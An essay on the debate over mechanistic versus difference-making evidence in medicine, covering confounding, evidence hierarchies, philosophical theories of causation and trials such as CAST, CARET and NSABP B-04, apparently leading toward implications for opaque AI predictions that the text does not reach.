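# Mechanistic and difference-making evidence in medicine, and what the debate implies for opaque AI predictions

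## The two kinds of evidence and how medicine came to rank them

Doctors, statisticians and philosophers disagree about which evidence is needed to show that a medical treatment works. Two kinds are in dispute, and both were available for casirivimab and imdevimab, laboratory-made antibodies that doctors gave together to infected patients during the covid-19 pandemic. One kind is evidence about whether patients who get the pair do better than patients who don't. The other is evidence about how the antibodies would work inside the body to keep a patient alive.

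At first the two answers agreed. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 found that the antibodies reduced deaths, and researchers knew that they neutralised the virus by binding to the spike protein on its surface. The World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant took over, with an altered spike, and the antibodies neutralised it far less well in the test tube. Although nobody had run a trial against the new variants, the guideline panel concluded that the drugs were very unlikely to work any longer and recommended strongly against them. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) recount this decision in *Core GRADE 5*, part of a manual for people who write medical guidelines. The old trials were still sound for the patients in them, but laboratory evidence about how the drugs worked had changed the advice.

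### What the terms mean

*Difference-making evidence* is evidence that an effect varies with its supposed cause after controlling for other explanations of the link. The standard example is a trial result.

A *mechanism* is whatever brings the effect about. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), the philosopher Jon Williamson counts two kinds of thing as mechanisms. One is a set of parts and activities whose organisation is responsible for some phenomenon, such as the heart pumping blood. The other is a continuous process, such as the electrical signal that travels along a lead from a pacemaker to the heart muscle. Many mechanisms combine the two.

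*Mechanistic evidence* is evidence that such a mechanism exists, or evidence of what it consists of, and it can come from any kind of study. Williamson lists cell cultures, imaging, autopsies, animal experiments, computer simulations, established theory and clinical studies. A trial that tracked deaths and the amount of virus in patients' blood could supply both kinds of evidence. A good deal of confusion in this debate comes from treating the distinction as one between trials and laboratory work.

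*Mechanistic reasoning* is the further step of inferring from knowledge of a mechanism whether a treatment will have some effect. The covid panel took that step. The evidence and the reasoning can differ a lot in quality. Someone may know for certain that a drug blocks a particular receptor and still be wrong that it helps patients, because other processes in the body may interfere at any point between blocking the receptor and improving the patient's survival.

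### Confounding, and what randomisation does about it

Comparing people who took a treatment with people who didn't can be misleading, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. A *confounder* is a factor linked to both the supposed cause and the effect, which can make them correlate although neither causes the other. In a deliberately simplified example from *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), overcrowded housing leads people to drink more and also gives them tuberculosis. Drinkers would then have more tuberculosis even if alcohol had no effect on the disease.

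An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a pneumonia drug has no effect. Of 2,000 patients, half have a mild case and half a severe one, and 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases die whether or not they get the drug. Doctors worry about side effects in very sick people, so they give the drug mostly to the mild cases. The upper half of the table shows the result. The lower half shows what would happen to the same patients if a coin toss decided who got the drug, ignoring chance variation.

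| Who decides | Severity | Patients on the drug | Deaths | Patients without it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Mild | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| | Severe | 200 | 80 | 800 | 320 |
| | **All** | **1,000** | **160 (16%)** | **1,000** | **340 (34%)** |
| Chance | Mild | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| | Severe | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| | **All** | **1,000** | **250 (25%)** | **1,000** | **250 (25%)** |

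The observational comparison makes a useless drug seem to cut deaths by more than half, while the randomised one correctly shows no effect.

An analyst who had recorded severity could correct for it by comparing patients whose cases were equally severe. Among mild cases, 10% died with the drug and 10% without; among severe cases, 40% died either way. Williamson states the general requirement in terms of probability. If A is the treatment, B the outcome and C the confounders, one needs to establish that A and B remain probabilistically dependent given C, that is, that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | not-A, C). In the example, the two probabilities are equal when C is severity.

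But this repair only works for confounders that somebody thought of and measured. If no one recorded how sick the patients were, we can only compare the raw figures, 16% and 34%. Randomisation works without such records, because when a coin toss assigns patients to groups, their assignment can't depend on severity, age, income or even a gene nobody has discovered.

That guarantee holds only on average, and a small trial can end up with unbalanced groups by chance. Suppose 20 patients from the same invented population, ten of them severe, are split at random into two groups of ten. About 18% of the time, one group will get seven or more of the severe cases. With a seven-to-three split, the expected death rates are 31% and 19%, even though the drug does nothing. Berg, Durrer and colleagues, who are physiologists and public health researchers, warn in *The state of mechanistic research in the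 evidence‐based medicine era* (2025) that randomisation does not deal with confounders if the sample is too small or the researchers carry it out badly.

Randomisation also acts only at the moment of assignment. Afterwards, staff may care for one group more attentively than the other (performance bias) or measure its outcomes differently (detection bias). Researchers who record dozens of outcomes will also probably find a chance difference in one of them. Where they can, trialists therefore keep patients and staff from knowing who received which treatment, and they choose the main outcome in advance.

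### Surrogate endpoints

Choosing which outcome to measure is a separate problem. Deaths and fractures may take years to accumulate, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as bone density for fractures or the amount of HIV in the blood for death from AIDS.

Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of two ways of widening a narrowed heart valve, one through a catheter and one by surgery. Patients want to know whether their heart failure will come back, but the six randomised trials, with 458 patients in total, measured the area of the valve opening at 30 months rather than long-term symptoms. The reviewers inferred symptoms from area and rated the certainty of the evidence very low, partly because of that inference and partly because the results were imprecise and inconsistent.

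How much a surrogate lowers confidence in a trial's evidence depends on how likely the real outcome is to follow the surrogate. In patients with end-stage kidney disease, disturbed calcium and phosphate levels can lead to fractures and heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the certainty of a trial's evidence by two levels if it measured only blood chemistry, but perhaps by just one if it measured bone density or calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, which are more direct precursors of fractures and heart attacks. They consider surrogates the kind of mismatch most likely to require a lower rating, because treatments that improve a surrogate have so often failed to improve the outcomes that matter.

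A randomised trial with a surrogate endpoint thus gives difference-making evidence about the surrogate, but inferring whether the treatment helps patients requires either mechanistic reasoning or evidence from earlier trials that the surrogate and patients' outcomes changed together.

### From physiology to the hierarchy of evidence

For most of its modern history, scientific medicine put mechanisms first. Experimental physiology developed in France and Germany in the early 19th century, when researchers rejected the idea of a special life force and tried to explain the body through physics and chemistry. Its practical aim, as Berg and colleagues describe it, was to give physicians a theoretical framework for their decisions. Its best-known advocate was the French physiologist Claude Bernard, whose *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* appeared in 1865. Bernard wanted doctors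 to find the exact conditions that produce each phenomenon in the body, and he distrusted averages. If a remedy cured some patients and failed in others, he took that as a sign that nobody yet understood it.

A century later the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill faced a question that physiology had not settled and that no one could ethically randomise, namely whether things like cigarettes and workplace dust cause disease. In 1965 he set out nine "viewpoints" from which to judge whether an association is causal:

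- strength of the association
- consistency across different studies
- specificity (the exposure goes with one disease and not with everything)
- temporality (the cause comes before the effect)
- dose-response (more exposure, more disease)
- biological plausibility
- coherence with what is known of the disease
- experiment (does removing the exposure reduce the disease?)
- analogy with causes already established

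Hill did not mean these viewpoints as a checklist, as Shimonovich and colleagues stress, though people often call them criteria. The viewpoints cover both kinds of evidence. Strength, consistency, dose-response and experiment are about whether the exposure makes a difference, while plausibility and coherence are about mechanism. Hill did not treat the mechanistic ones as strict requirements. He wrote that plausibility was something "we cannot demand", since it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He was a little firmer on coherence, writing that a causal reading of the data should not "seriously conflict" with the known facts of the disease.

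The ranking came from a 1979 report by a Canadian task force on the routine medical check-up, which briefly explained how it had prioritised studies of whether interventions work. It put well-designed randomised trials first, then well-designed cohort and case-control studies (which observe groups of people without assigning them to anything), then other comparative studies, then expert opinion. In *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* (2026), Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, defends the original passage but criticises how people later used it. She argues that they turned a reasonable rule for one sort of question into a reason to prefer any trial to any observational study, regardless of quality, and that mechanistic evidence was undervalued as a result.

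Evidence-based medicine (EBM), a movement that emerged in the early 1990s, made the ranking of evidence part of its programme. In 1996 the physician David Sackett and colleagues defined EBM as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. Hardly anyone objects to that definition, as Williamson remarks, but what counts as the best evidence is controversial.

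According to Berg and colleagues, EBM's founders demoted mechanisms because theories built on mechanistic studies had repeatedly failed to predict what treatments did to patients, and some had led to harmful practices. A later example is hormone replacement therapy, which many believed would protect postmenopausal women against heart disease. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial, the combination of oestrogen and progestin raised the risk of both cardiovascular disease and breast cancer. Berg and colleagues agree that mechanistic studies should rank low as direct guides to treatment, but they don't think this rank reflects the studies' scientific worth. They add that a trial of a new treatment would rarely be ethical without some theoretical reason to expect a benefit.

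### Where mechanism stands in the current rankings

Two systems for ranking evidence matter most today. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine first produced its *levels of evidence* in 1998, for doctors who need an answer fast. In the March 2009 version, the lowest level, level 5, was expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal, or "based on physiology, bench research or 'first principles'".

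*The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) revised the ranking. For whether a treatment helps, level 1 consists of systematic reviews of randomised trials, along with trials that randomise the order of treatments within a single patient. Level 2 consists of individual randomised trials and observational studies with a dramatic effect. Level 3 is non-randomised studies that follow a comparison group, and level 4 is case series and other weaker designs. The revision removed expert opinion and made level 5 "mechanism-based reasoning", which is also the lowest level for harms, diagnostic tests and screening. The centre's website still used this table, as version 2.1, in August 2026.

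The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks evidence higher the lower its risk of confounding. It also warns that hierarchies encourage people to stop using their judgement, and that there will always be exceptions. As worded, level 5 ranks an inference and leaves open how good the evidence for a mechanism may be. Williamson's objection still applies, because even excellent evidence for a mechanism can't rank above level 5 unless it comes from a clinical study.

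Most guideline panels and systematic reviewers use the other system, GRADE. For each outcome, they rate their certainty in the body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low, according to *Core GRADE 4*. In the handbook of Cochrane, the international network that produces systematic reviews, Schünemann and Higgins list five grounds for lowering a rating: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Three other grounds can raise a rating, mainly for non-randomised studies: a large effect, a dose-response gradient, and confounding that would, if anything, have hidden the effect.

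Neither list includes mechanism. GRADE considers it under indirectness, its term for a mismatch between the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies and those in the question at hand. Guyatt and colleagues write that when no data exist on whether an effect differs in, say, older people, the judgement rests on mechanistic reasoning, which they call "less secure". A GRADE concept paper, *Biological plausibility in environmental health systematic reviews*, also places knowledge of mechanisms under indirectness. The covid panel could act on a test-tube result in this way, because the altered spike made the old trials very indirect. Knowledge of a mechanism can lower a rating or keep it from being lowered, but it is not among the grounds for raising one.

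The GRADE working group has been publishing chapters of a new manual, the *GRADE Book*, since 2024. It expects the book to replace the old handbook, last fully updated in 2013, by the end of 2026. The 2025 *Core GRADE* series keeps the same starting levels for trials and other studies.

Many supporters of EBM do accept some uses of mechanistic reasoning. *Evidence based mechanistic reasoning* lists these as generating hypotheses, ruling out implausible ones, judging whether a result generalises, and supporting a treatment when nothing stronger is available. The dispute is about whether good trials can establish that a treatment works without evidence of how it works, and what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Some hold that good trials are enough. Others hold the Russo-Williamson thesis, that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both a correlation and a mechanism that accounts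 for it. Supporters of this thesis founded the EBM+ group in 2017 to have mechanistic evidence assessed alongside clinical studies. Greenhalgh, following the philosophers Phyllis Illari and Federica Russo, argues that the two kinds of evidence cannot be separated because whoever designs a trial already relies on assumptions about mechanisms. The debate continues an older one in philosophy about whether causing something means making a difference to it or producing it.

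## Two accounts of causation: making a difference and producing an effect

Philosophers have mostly tried to define causation in one of two ways. On difference-making theories, a cause changes whether its effect happens, or how likely or large it is. On production theories, a cause brings about its effect through some process or mechanism. A drug that works usually does both, so doctors can ignore the distinction most of the time. The two kinds of theory have different implications in some awkward cases, several of which occur in ordinary medicine.

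### Difference-making theories

The simplest difference-making account uses probability. Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, summarise it as follows: A is a positive cause of B if P(B | A) > P(B), and a preventive if P(B | A) < P(B). This definition alone counts some mere correlations as causal. In the invented pneumonia example, where doctors chose who got a useless drug, 16% of the treated patients died compared with 25% of all patients, so the drug would count as preventing death. Probabilistic theorists therefore add that a correlation may also be due to a common cause, which in this example is how sick the patients were.

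The American philosopher David Lewis instead analysed causation between single events. On his counterfactual theory, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. For example, a bacterium caused Mr Jones's stomach ulcer if he would not have the ulcer had he never been infected.

A child with measles gets a fever and then a rash. The virus causes both, but the fever would seem to cause the rash if we reasoned that without the fever she wouldn't have had measles, and so wouldn't have had the rash. Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, gives a rule that blocks this reasoning. We imagine changing the world just enough to remove the supposed cause at the moment it occurs, then let events run forward under the laws of nature. If we remove only the fever, the virus is still there, so the rash still comes.

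James Woodward's interventionist theory uses an imagined experiment instead of an imagined absence. A causes B if changing A would change B, and if the relation between them would remain stable under such changes. Heavy smokers often have yellow fingers, so yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer, but they do not cause it, because bleaching them would not change the risk.

Statisticians put a number on the difference. For each patient, let Y(1) be the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, scoring death as 1 and survival as 0. These are the patient's *potential outcomes*. Only one of them ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single patient. The average effect is

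E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E[ ] means the average over the whole population. It is the death rate if everyone got the treatment minus the death rate if nobody did. For the useless pneumonia drug it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The raw comparison of the patients whom doctors chose to treat with the rest gives 0.16 − 0.34 = −0.18. Randomisation makes each group representative, on average, of the whole population, so the difference between the groups in a trial estimates the average effect.

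A drug that would save ten patients in a hundred and kill ten others has an average effect of zero, but by Lewis's definition it causes ten deaths. In *Clinical Trials and Causation*, Kenneth Schaffner argues that the concept of causation in trials is less clear than most statisticians and regulators suppose. To him, counterfactuals about manipulating a cause seem to fit physiology, but he finds it unclear how they relate to the probabilistic causation of epidemiologists.

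### Production theories

According to the process theories of Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, a cause is physically connected to its effect. Something must pass from one to the other, either a *mark* (a change that the process carries) or a conserved quantity such as electric charge or angular momentum. Radiotherapy fits this account well because the beam carries energy from the machine into the tumour, where it damages the DNA.

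Few treatments are like that. Medical researchers don't usually explain how a vaccine protects a child by adding up charge and momentum. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver instead describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon, which is much closer to the explanations in medical textbooks. For a vaccine, the entities include immune cells and antibodies, and the activities include recognising a virus and binding to it.

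Gillies (2017), in *Mechanisms in medicine*, uses the case of anthrax, whose mechanism the bacteriologist Robert Koch worked out, to argue for explaining mechanisms in terms of causes. He thinks the gap between his approach and that of Machamer, Darden and Craver is smaller than it looks, but prefers his own where they differ. If he is right, production theorists can't define a cause by its mechanism without circularity, because the mechanism is itself defined by its causes.

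Salmon's tradition has always treated mechanisms as a supplement to statistics. In lecture slides, Campaner (2016) sets out a two-step model of explanation in which researchers first find the statistically relevant factors and then specify the mechanism behind them. Without the second step the statistics explain nothing, but researchers need the statistics to pick out the causal processes.

### Effects that would have happened anyway

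Suppose an antibiotic clears a woman's infection on Tuesday, and her immune system would have cleared it by Friday. The drug produced her recovery by killing the bacteria, but she would have recovered without it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. If a trial enrolled only patients like her and counted recoveries after two weeks, Y(1) would equal Y(0) for everyone and the average effect would be zero.

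The obvious reply is that she wouldn't have recovered *on Tuesday*. For medicine this is often good enough, since a trial that measured time to recovery would find the difference. Hall doesn't think the reply rescues the counterfactual theory in general, and he borrows an example from Stephen Yablo to show why. Suzy throws a rock that shatters a bottle. Billy has also thrown a computer-guided rock, programmed to shatter the bottle at exactly the same moment and in exactly the same way if Suzy's throw deviates at all. Her throw doesn't deviate, so Billy's rock never intervenes. Her throw shattered the bottle, although neither the time nor the manner of the shattering depended on it.

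Lewis also proposed a repair that counts A as a cause of B if a chain of dependence links them. Suppose a nurse has a second antibiotic ready and puts it away after the first is injected. The recovery doesn't depend on the injection, because she would otherwise have given the second drug. But it does depend on the first drug still being in the blood an hour later, when the second is no longer at hand, and that depends on the injection, so the injection counts as a cause. The repair fails for Suzy and Billy because Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits the bottle and would have broken it anyway, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight.

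One might also look for a difference with the backup removed. In a patient with no working immune system, the antibiotic would make an obvious difference. Williamson points out that this isn't always possible. An unstable atom may decay to its ground state through either of two intermediate states but never through both. Whichever state it enters causes it to reach the ground state, but entering that state may not make the outcome any more probable. No one can remove one route and still vary whether the atom takes the other. Medical examples of this kind are hard to find.

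### Absences and double prevention

The opposite mismatch is much more common in medicine. In Hall's example, Suzy is now flying a bomber to its target. Billy, in an escort fighter far away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from his plane to hers. Hall calls this *double prevention* because one event prevents another that would have prevented a third.

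Cancer drugs called checkpoint inhibitors work this way. Some tumour cells carry a protein that restrains T cells, the immune cells that could kill them. The drug blocks the restraining signal, and the T cells attack. The drug may well be attached to the T cell that kills the tumour cell, but no energy or signal passes from the drug to the tumour. It only stops a signal from reaching the T cell. Process theorists will struggle to count this as causation. Machamer, Darden and Craver can arguably account for it more easily, since blocking can be one of the activities in a mechanism and appears throughout textbook diagrams.

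Hall argues that counterfactual theorists need three principles to handle various cases of overdetermination, and that all three fail if dependence alone counts as causation.

- *Locality*: an unbroken chain in space and time connects a cause to its effect. Billy's shot has no such connection to the bombing.
- *Intrinsicness*: whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on its surroundings. Yet the same drug could bind to the same kind of T cell in a patient whose tumour sends no restraining signal. The T cell would kill the tumour just as before, but the drug would have had nothing to do with it.
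- *Transitivity*: a cause of a cause is itself a cause. Suppose penicillin gives a man a severe allergic reaction and a doctor saves him with adrenaline. His survival depends on the adrenaline, and the adrenaline depends on the penicillin, so the penicillin helped cause his survival.

Hall avoids that last conclusion by distinguishing two causal relations, production and dependence. This lets him keep all three principles and the claim that dependence is causation. On his account, the principles are true of production, while dependence needs no connecting process.

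Causation involving absences is a matter of dependence. If a doctor fails to give an anticoagulant and the patient gets a clot, the clot depends on the omission, but an omission can't physically act on anything. Williamson considers whether an imagined mechanism could take the place of an actual one. This works when cause and effect are both absences, as when failing to treat a patient leads to the lack of a heartbeat, because treatment would have led to a heartbeat by an ordinary mechanism. It doesn't work for the clot, because the corresponding positive case is a treatment that leads to *no* clot, and so the effect is still an absence.

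On the dependence account, though, too many absences count as causes. The clot also depends on the hospital gardener's failure to give the anticoagulant. Hall knows of this problem and sets it aside by choosing uncontroversial examples. He also admits that he has no positive argument for sorting the principles into exactly two groups, and offers the division as a working hypothesis.

Others have tried to redraw the distinction. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that stopping something from preventing an effect counts as causation only if the prevention has already begun. By that test, a checkpoint drug causes the tumour's death only if the T cells were already restrained when it arrived. An oncologist would have little reason to care about this difference. Andreas and Guenther (2022) claim that a single analysis can handle both overdetermination and double prevention,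 which would remove much of the motivation for splitting the concept of causation. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation, since events depend on one another in many ways. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main accounts gives a complete reductive analysis, though some of them help to distinguish several useful concepts.

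### A single epistemic theory, or several concepts

Russo and Williamson accept that the counterexamples defeat both families, but they don't conclude that there are two kinds of causation. On their *epistemic* theory, causal claims make up a map of the inferences people may draw. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is shorthand for many such inferences, including that smokers will get the disease more often, that quitting lowers the risk, and that a patient's smoking may help explain his tumour. They insist that this doesn't make causality a matter of opinion, because some maps lead to better predictions and explanations than others. *Calibration for epistemic causality* (Williamson, 2019) compares the theory with those that treat probability as rational degree of belief. Most defenders of those theories also require the beliefs to be calibrated, so a person can't simply choose them.

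Russo and Williamson argue mainly from medical practice. Researchers typically want both difference-making evidence and evidence of a mechanism, and Bradford Hill's viewpoints draw on both kinds. If causing were only making a difference, good difference-making evidence would establish a causal claim, and it would be hard to see why researchers still wanted a mechanism; if it were only a mechanism, they would not need statistics once they knew the mechanism. Russo and Williamson infer that neither family of accounts captures what a causal claim means.

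A pluralist can accept all of that evidence and still say that medicine has more than one concept of cause. Campaner and Galavotti (2012), in *Evidence and the Assessment of Causal Relations in the Health Sciences*, hold that a manipulative notion and a mechanistic notion are both fundamental in medicine, and that which one matters depends on the context. They call their method "bottom-up" because it starts from the practice of particular medical disciplines. One of their cases is scurvy, which James Lind found how to prevent in 1753, although researchers did not identify the missing substance, ascorbic acid (vitamin C), until 1928. A naval surgeon who wanted healthy sailors could manage with the manipulative notion, but a biochemist studying what the disease does to the body would need the mechanistic one.

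Russo and Williamson could answer that researchers often want both kinds of evidence for the *same* claim, which would be strange if each kind concerned a different concept of causation. But a pluralist might say that these researchers are making two claims in one sentence: that a treatment would change the outcome, and that it would do so in a certain way. Medical usage alone doesn't seem to settle which reading is right.

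Stefan Dragulinescu objects on different grounds that the epistemic theory needs a more straightforward answer about what makes a causal claim true. On Russo and Williamson's account, mechanisms and difference-making relations make causal claims true indirectly, by making the inferences succeed. But those relations were there before anyone inferred anything, so one can still ask why they aren't themselves the causation. In later work, Dragulinescu stood by his criticism and still rejected the theory of causality, but he accepted some of the advice about evidence that came with it, conceding that combining mechanisms with population studies should help in applying results to new populations.

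### Why a theory of causes doesn't settle the evidence

That combination is consistent, because the evidence for something need not be part of what it is. Doctors diagnose a heart attack from an electrical trace and from a protein that leaks into the blood, and they often want both. It does not follow that a heart attack is partly a trace and partly a protein, or that the term "heart attack" stands for a set of permitted inferences.

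The same gap weakens Russo and Williamson's argument from practice. Someone who thinks that causing is only making a difference can still ask for evidence of a mechanism, because it helps to show whether a confounder explains an observed correlation. Those who think that causing is production can likewise accept a trial without any laboratory work, because a large effect in a well-run trial is good evidence that *some* mechanism exists.

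Williamson says that the Russo-Williamson thesis, the view that a causal claim normally needs evidence of both correlation and mechanism, concerns only evidence and has no direct implication for the nature of causality. He and Russo used the thesis as a premise in arguing for the epistemic theory of causality. In their 2010 paper, they then appeal to that theory in arguing for changes to EBM's hierarchy of evidence. Because the theory rests on the thesis, it gives a doctor who doubts the thesis no new reason to believe it. She would want to know how often good trials mislead, and whether knowledge of mechanisms is reliable enough to catch the mistakes.

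## The view that good trials are enough

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (EBM), doubts that knowledge of mechanisms is reliable enough to catch a trial's mistakes. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), he argues that a well-controlled clinical study can establish that a treatment works without any account of how it works, and that predictions from mechanisms go wrong more easily than philosophers tend to assume. But he thinks EBM ranks the best of these predictions too low, and he sets two conditions for recognising them.

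### Howick's argument

Howick considers only outcomes that matter to patients, such as feeling better or living longer. On his view, mechanistic evidence about these outcomes is the whole chain of inference from the mechanism to the treatment's effect on them. A description of the mechanism alone is not evidence about them, even if it is true. For hormone replacement therapy, the chain was roughly this: the body absorbs the oestrogen, the oestrogen binds to receptors on various cells, blood fats fall, blood vessels widen, clots form less easily, and so fewer women have heart attacks.

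A long chain of mechanistic reasoning is fragile even when every link looks good. If each of five links independently has a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Howick points out that we can't assume that mechanisms in the body are independent, so we can't be confident in this calculation.

Howick also claims that good comparative studies don't need such a chain to support them. Doctors used aspirin and general anaesthetics without one, and they treat the tremor of advanced Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain although, when Howick wrote, researchers could not say with any certainty how this worked. Doctors also give trial results priority over mechanisms when the two conflict. Resting to recover from illness and giving growth hormone to patients who are losing tissue both had a physiological rationale, but well-controlled studies suggested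 that they were useless or harmful.

Russo and Williamson support their thesis partly with a historical case. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers after childbirth, and his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because no germ theory existed to explain it. Howick draws the opposite lesson from the same case, arguing that doctors would have saved many mothers and babies if they had acted on the comparative evidence alone.

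Russo and Williamson also argue that a correlation with no plausible mechanism behind it is probably spurious, like the one between storks and births. Howick agrees that correlations can mislead, but he thinks the solution is a better-controlled study. In one observational study of hormone therapy, researchers compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who didn't, and the hormone seemed to reduce deaths from everything except cancer. The proposed mechanism was consistent with the correlation, but a later randomised trial called both into question. The researchers on the observational study had noticed that women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. The two groups evidently differed in ways unrelated to oestrogen, although drawing that conclusion from the murders requires some prior idea of what oestrogen can do.

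A weaker claim is that only *implausible* treatments need a mechanism as well as a trial. Howick considers a study of prayer by Leonard Leibovici. In July 2000 Leibovici randomised 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and someone then prayed for one of the two groups. The patients in the prayer group had had shorter hospital stays (P = 0.01) and shorter fevers (P = 0.04), years before anyone prayed for them. One can reject this result because effects don't come before their causes. Howick thinks one can also reject it as weak trial evidence. Death rates, the main outcome, were similar in the two groups, it is unclear whether Leibovici had chosen the other two outcomes in advance, and the median stay differed by only a day.

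Williamson told Howick in correspondence that they were talking at cross-purposes. He had meant evidence *that* a linking mechanism exists, which a randomised trial could itself supply, not a prediction drawn from the mechanism. Howick replied that he couldn't see how a trial supplies this evidence without assuming that every effect has a mechanism. He added that if Williamson wants a mechanism *as well as* evidence that the treatment makes a difference, he seems to concede that the difference-making evidence is sufficient. This last point is hasty, because evidence that a treatment makes a difference can be good without being conclusive, and evidence of a mechanism might then strengthen the case.

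### When reasoning from mechanisms is good enough

Howick gives two main reasons why these chains of reasoning fail. The first is that people misidentify mechanisms or miss some of them. Every swallowed drug must pass through the body's metabolism, and a metabolic chart that Howick partly reproduces has 49 explanatory notes, some of them about gaps in what biochemists know. The second is that mechanisms may respond to a treatment in ways nobody foresaw. Manfred Hauben and Jeffrey Aronson listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Berg and colleagues similarly argue from physiology that several mechanisms usually operate at once in a living body and one can cancel another, so a safe prediction would require knowing all of them and how they interact.

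Howick therefore accepts mechanistic reasoning as support for a treatment only if

- researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment with the outcome, without obvious gaps, and have established how those mechanisms behave under the treatment; and
- the reasoning takes explicit account of how complex and probabilistic the mechanisms are.

Howick's example is a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that obstructs the airway. Researchers had strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Howick thinks this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe, at least once the short-term swelling it causes had gone down. Other researchers ran a trial anyway, which confirmed the prediction, and he wonders whether running it was ethical.

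The example supports mechanistic reasoning less than it seems to. Clinical studies had supplied the evidence that goitres shrink and that patients suffer no serious harm. Mechanistic reasoning supplied only the last link, about air moving through a pipe. If an acceptable chain needs clinical studies for nearly all of its links, very few new drugs will have one.

### Three mechanisms that failed in trials

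EBM's supporters most often cite the case of antiarrhythmic drugs. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so cardiologists inferred that they would prevent sudden deaths and prescribed them widely.

The US National Institutes of Health tested this inference in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. The investigators first gave the drugs to every patient, then randomised those whose extra beats had diminished to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs had already improved the surrogate endpoint in all the randomised patients. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, when 56 patients on the drugs and 22 on placebo had died. The final counts were 63 and 26. A follow-up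 trial of a related drug, moricizine, also ended early, after an excess of deaths and cardiac arrests in the first two weeks of treatment.

Beta-carotene had a different kind of support. People who eat more fruit and vegetables, and people with more beta-carotene in their blood, get less lung cancer. Beta-carotene is also an antioxidant, so researchers thought it might protect cells from the damage that leads to tumours. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), 18,314 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos took either beta-carotene with retinol, a form of vitamin A, or a placebo. The investigators stopped the supplements in January 1996, 21 months early, because more people were getting lung cancer on the supplements than on the placebo. A Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers had already found more lung cancer with beta-carotene, with 474 cases among the men who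 took it and 402 among the equally large group who didn't.

Radical mastectomy remained in use much longer. For most of the 20th century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. William Halsted, the American surgeon who made the operation standard, believed that the cancer spread outwards from the tumour in an orderly way, so a wider operation should remove more of it. In the early 1970s, investigators in a US trial called NSABP B-04 randomly assigned 1,079 women whose nodes seemed healthy on examination to have a radical mastectomy, removal of the breast alone, or removal of the breast followed by radiotherapy. In the group that had only the breast removed, surgeons took out the nodes later if disease appeared in them.

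After 25 years the investigators found no significant difference in survival between the groups. About 40% of the women who had the radical operation turned out to have cancer in their nodes. Because the operations were assigned at random, surgeons must have left cancerous nodes behind in roughly the same share of the women who had only the breast removed, yet women in that group did not die noticeably sooner.

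| Trial | Treatment and comparison | People in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Encainide or flecainide; placebo | 755; 743 | 63 deaths; 26 deaths |
| CAST II, first two weeks | Moricizine; placebo or no drug | 665; 660 | 17 deaths or cardiac arrests; 3 |
| CARET | Beta-carotene with retinol; placebo | 9,420; 8,894 | With supplements, lung cancer 28% more frequent and deaths 17% more frequent |
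| NSABP B-04, nodes apparently healthy | Radical mastectomy; removal of the breast alone | 362; 365 | With the smaller operation, death rate 1.03 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23) |

We can't tell from these cases how often predictions from mechanisms fail, because people who argue about evidence remember the disasters and rarely write about drugs that worked as pharmacologists expected. The mastectomy trial also confirmed one mechanistic prediction while refuting another. Bernard Fisher, the surgeon who led it, had a rival theory that cancer cells spread early through the blood, from which he predicted that wider surgery would make little difference.

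### The argument from manipulation

Bennett Holman objects that philosophers on both sides have left out the drug companies. In *Philosophers on Drugs* (2019), he calls their accounts of evidence "friction-free", because they assess methods as if everyone who used them wanted only the truth.

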